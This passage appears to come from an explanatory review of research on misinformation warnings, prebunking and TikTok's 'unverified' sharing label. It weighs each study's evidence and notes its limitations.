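Participants in Hartwig and colleagues' experiment watched an introductory video that, where relevant, encouraged them to explore the warning, and they answered questions after every post. But someone scrolling through TikTok can swipe past a warning without opening it. *Navigating Credibility on TikTok* (Anter and Kümpel, 2026) used diaries and interviews to study how young adults judge videos. The young adults relied mostly on their own knowledge and intuition, and only occasionally looked elsewhere, mainly in the comments.

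Noticing a warning may not be enough to change viewers' beliefs either. Jung showed 322 people a short series of videos in an imitation of TikTok. They noticed the misinformation flag on the last video, but it didn't make the video seem less credible. Extra warnings about misinformation also didn't reduce their belief in the false claim or their willingness to share it. The study was a single brief session, so it can't show what repeated flags would do.

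Studies of inoculation, which teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques before they encounter them, also show how much the setting matters. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, report that it has a limited effect in a feed, despite substantial evidence that it works when researchers test people directly. van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, had more success on Instagram. Among 806 users, those who received the training were 21 percentage points better at identifying manipulation in a headline, and the effect lasted five months. But the researchers measured this with a quiz, which prompts people to look for manipulation in a way that ordinary scrolling doesn't.

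A test of TikTok's "unverified" label measured actual sharing, which is more direct evidence than a stated intention to share. Hernandez, a TikTok product manager, describes a banner on the video and a prompt that asks anyone trying to share it whether to cancel or "share anyway". Irrational Labs, the consulting firm that helped design the prompts, reports that they reduced shares by 24% compared with a control group. However, this result comes from the designers, who say that legal limits restrict what they can publish.

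The 24% figure also doesn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. The pause before sharing could have reduced shares even if viewers still believed the video. Some of the "unverified" videos people decided not to share may have been true.
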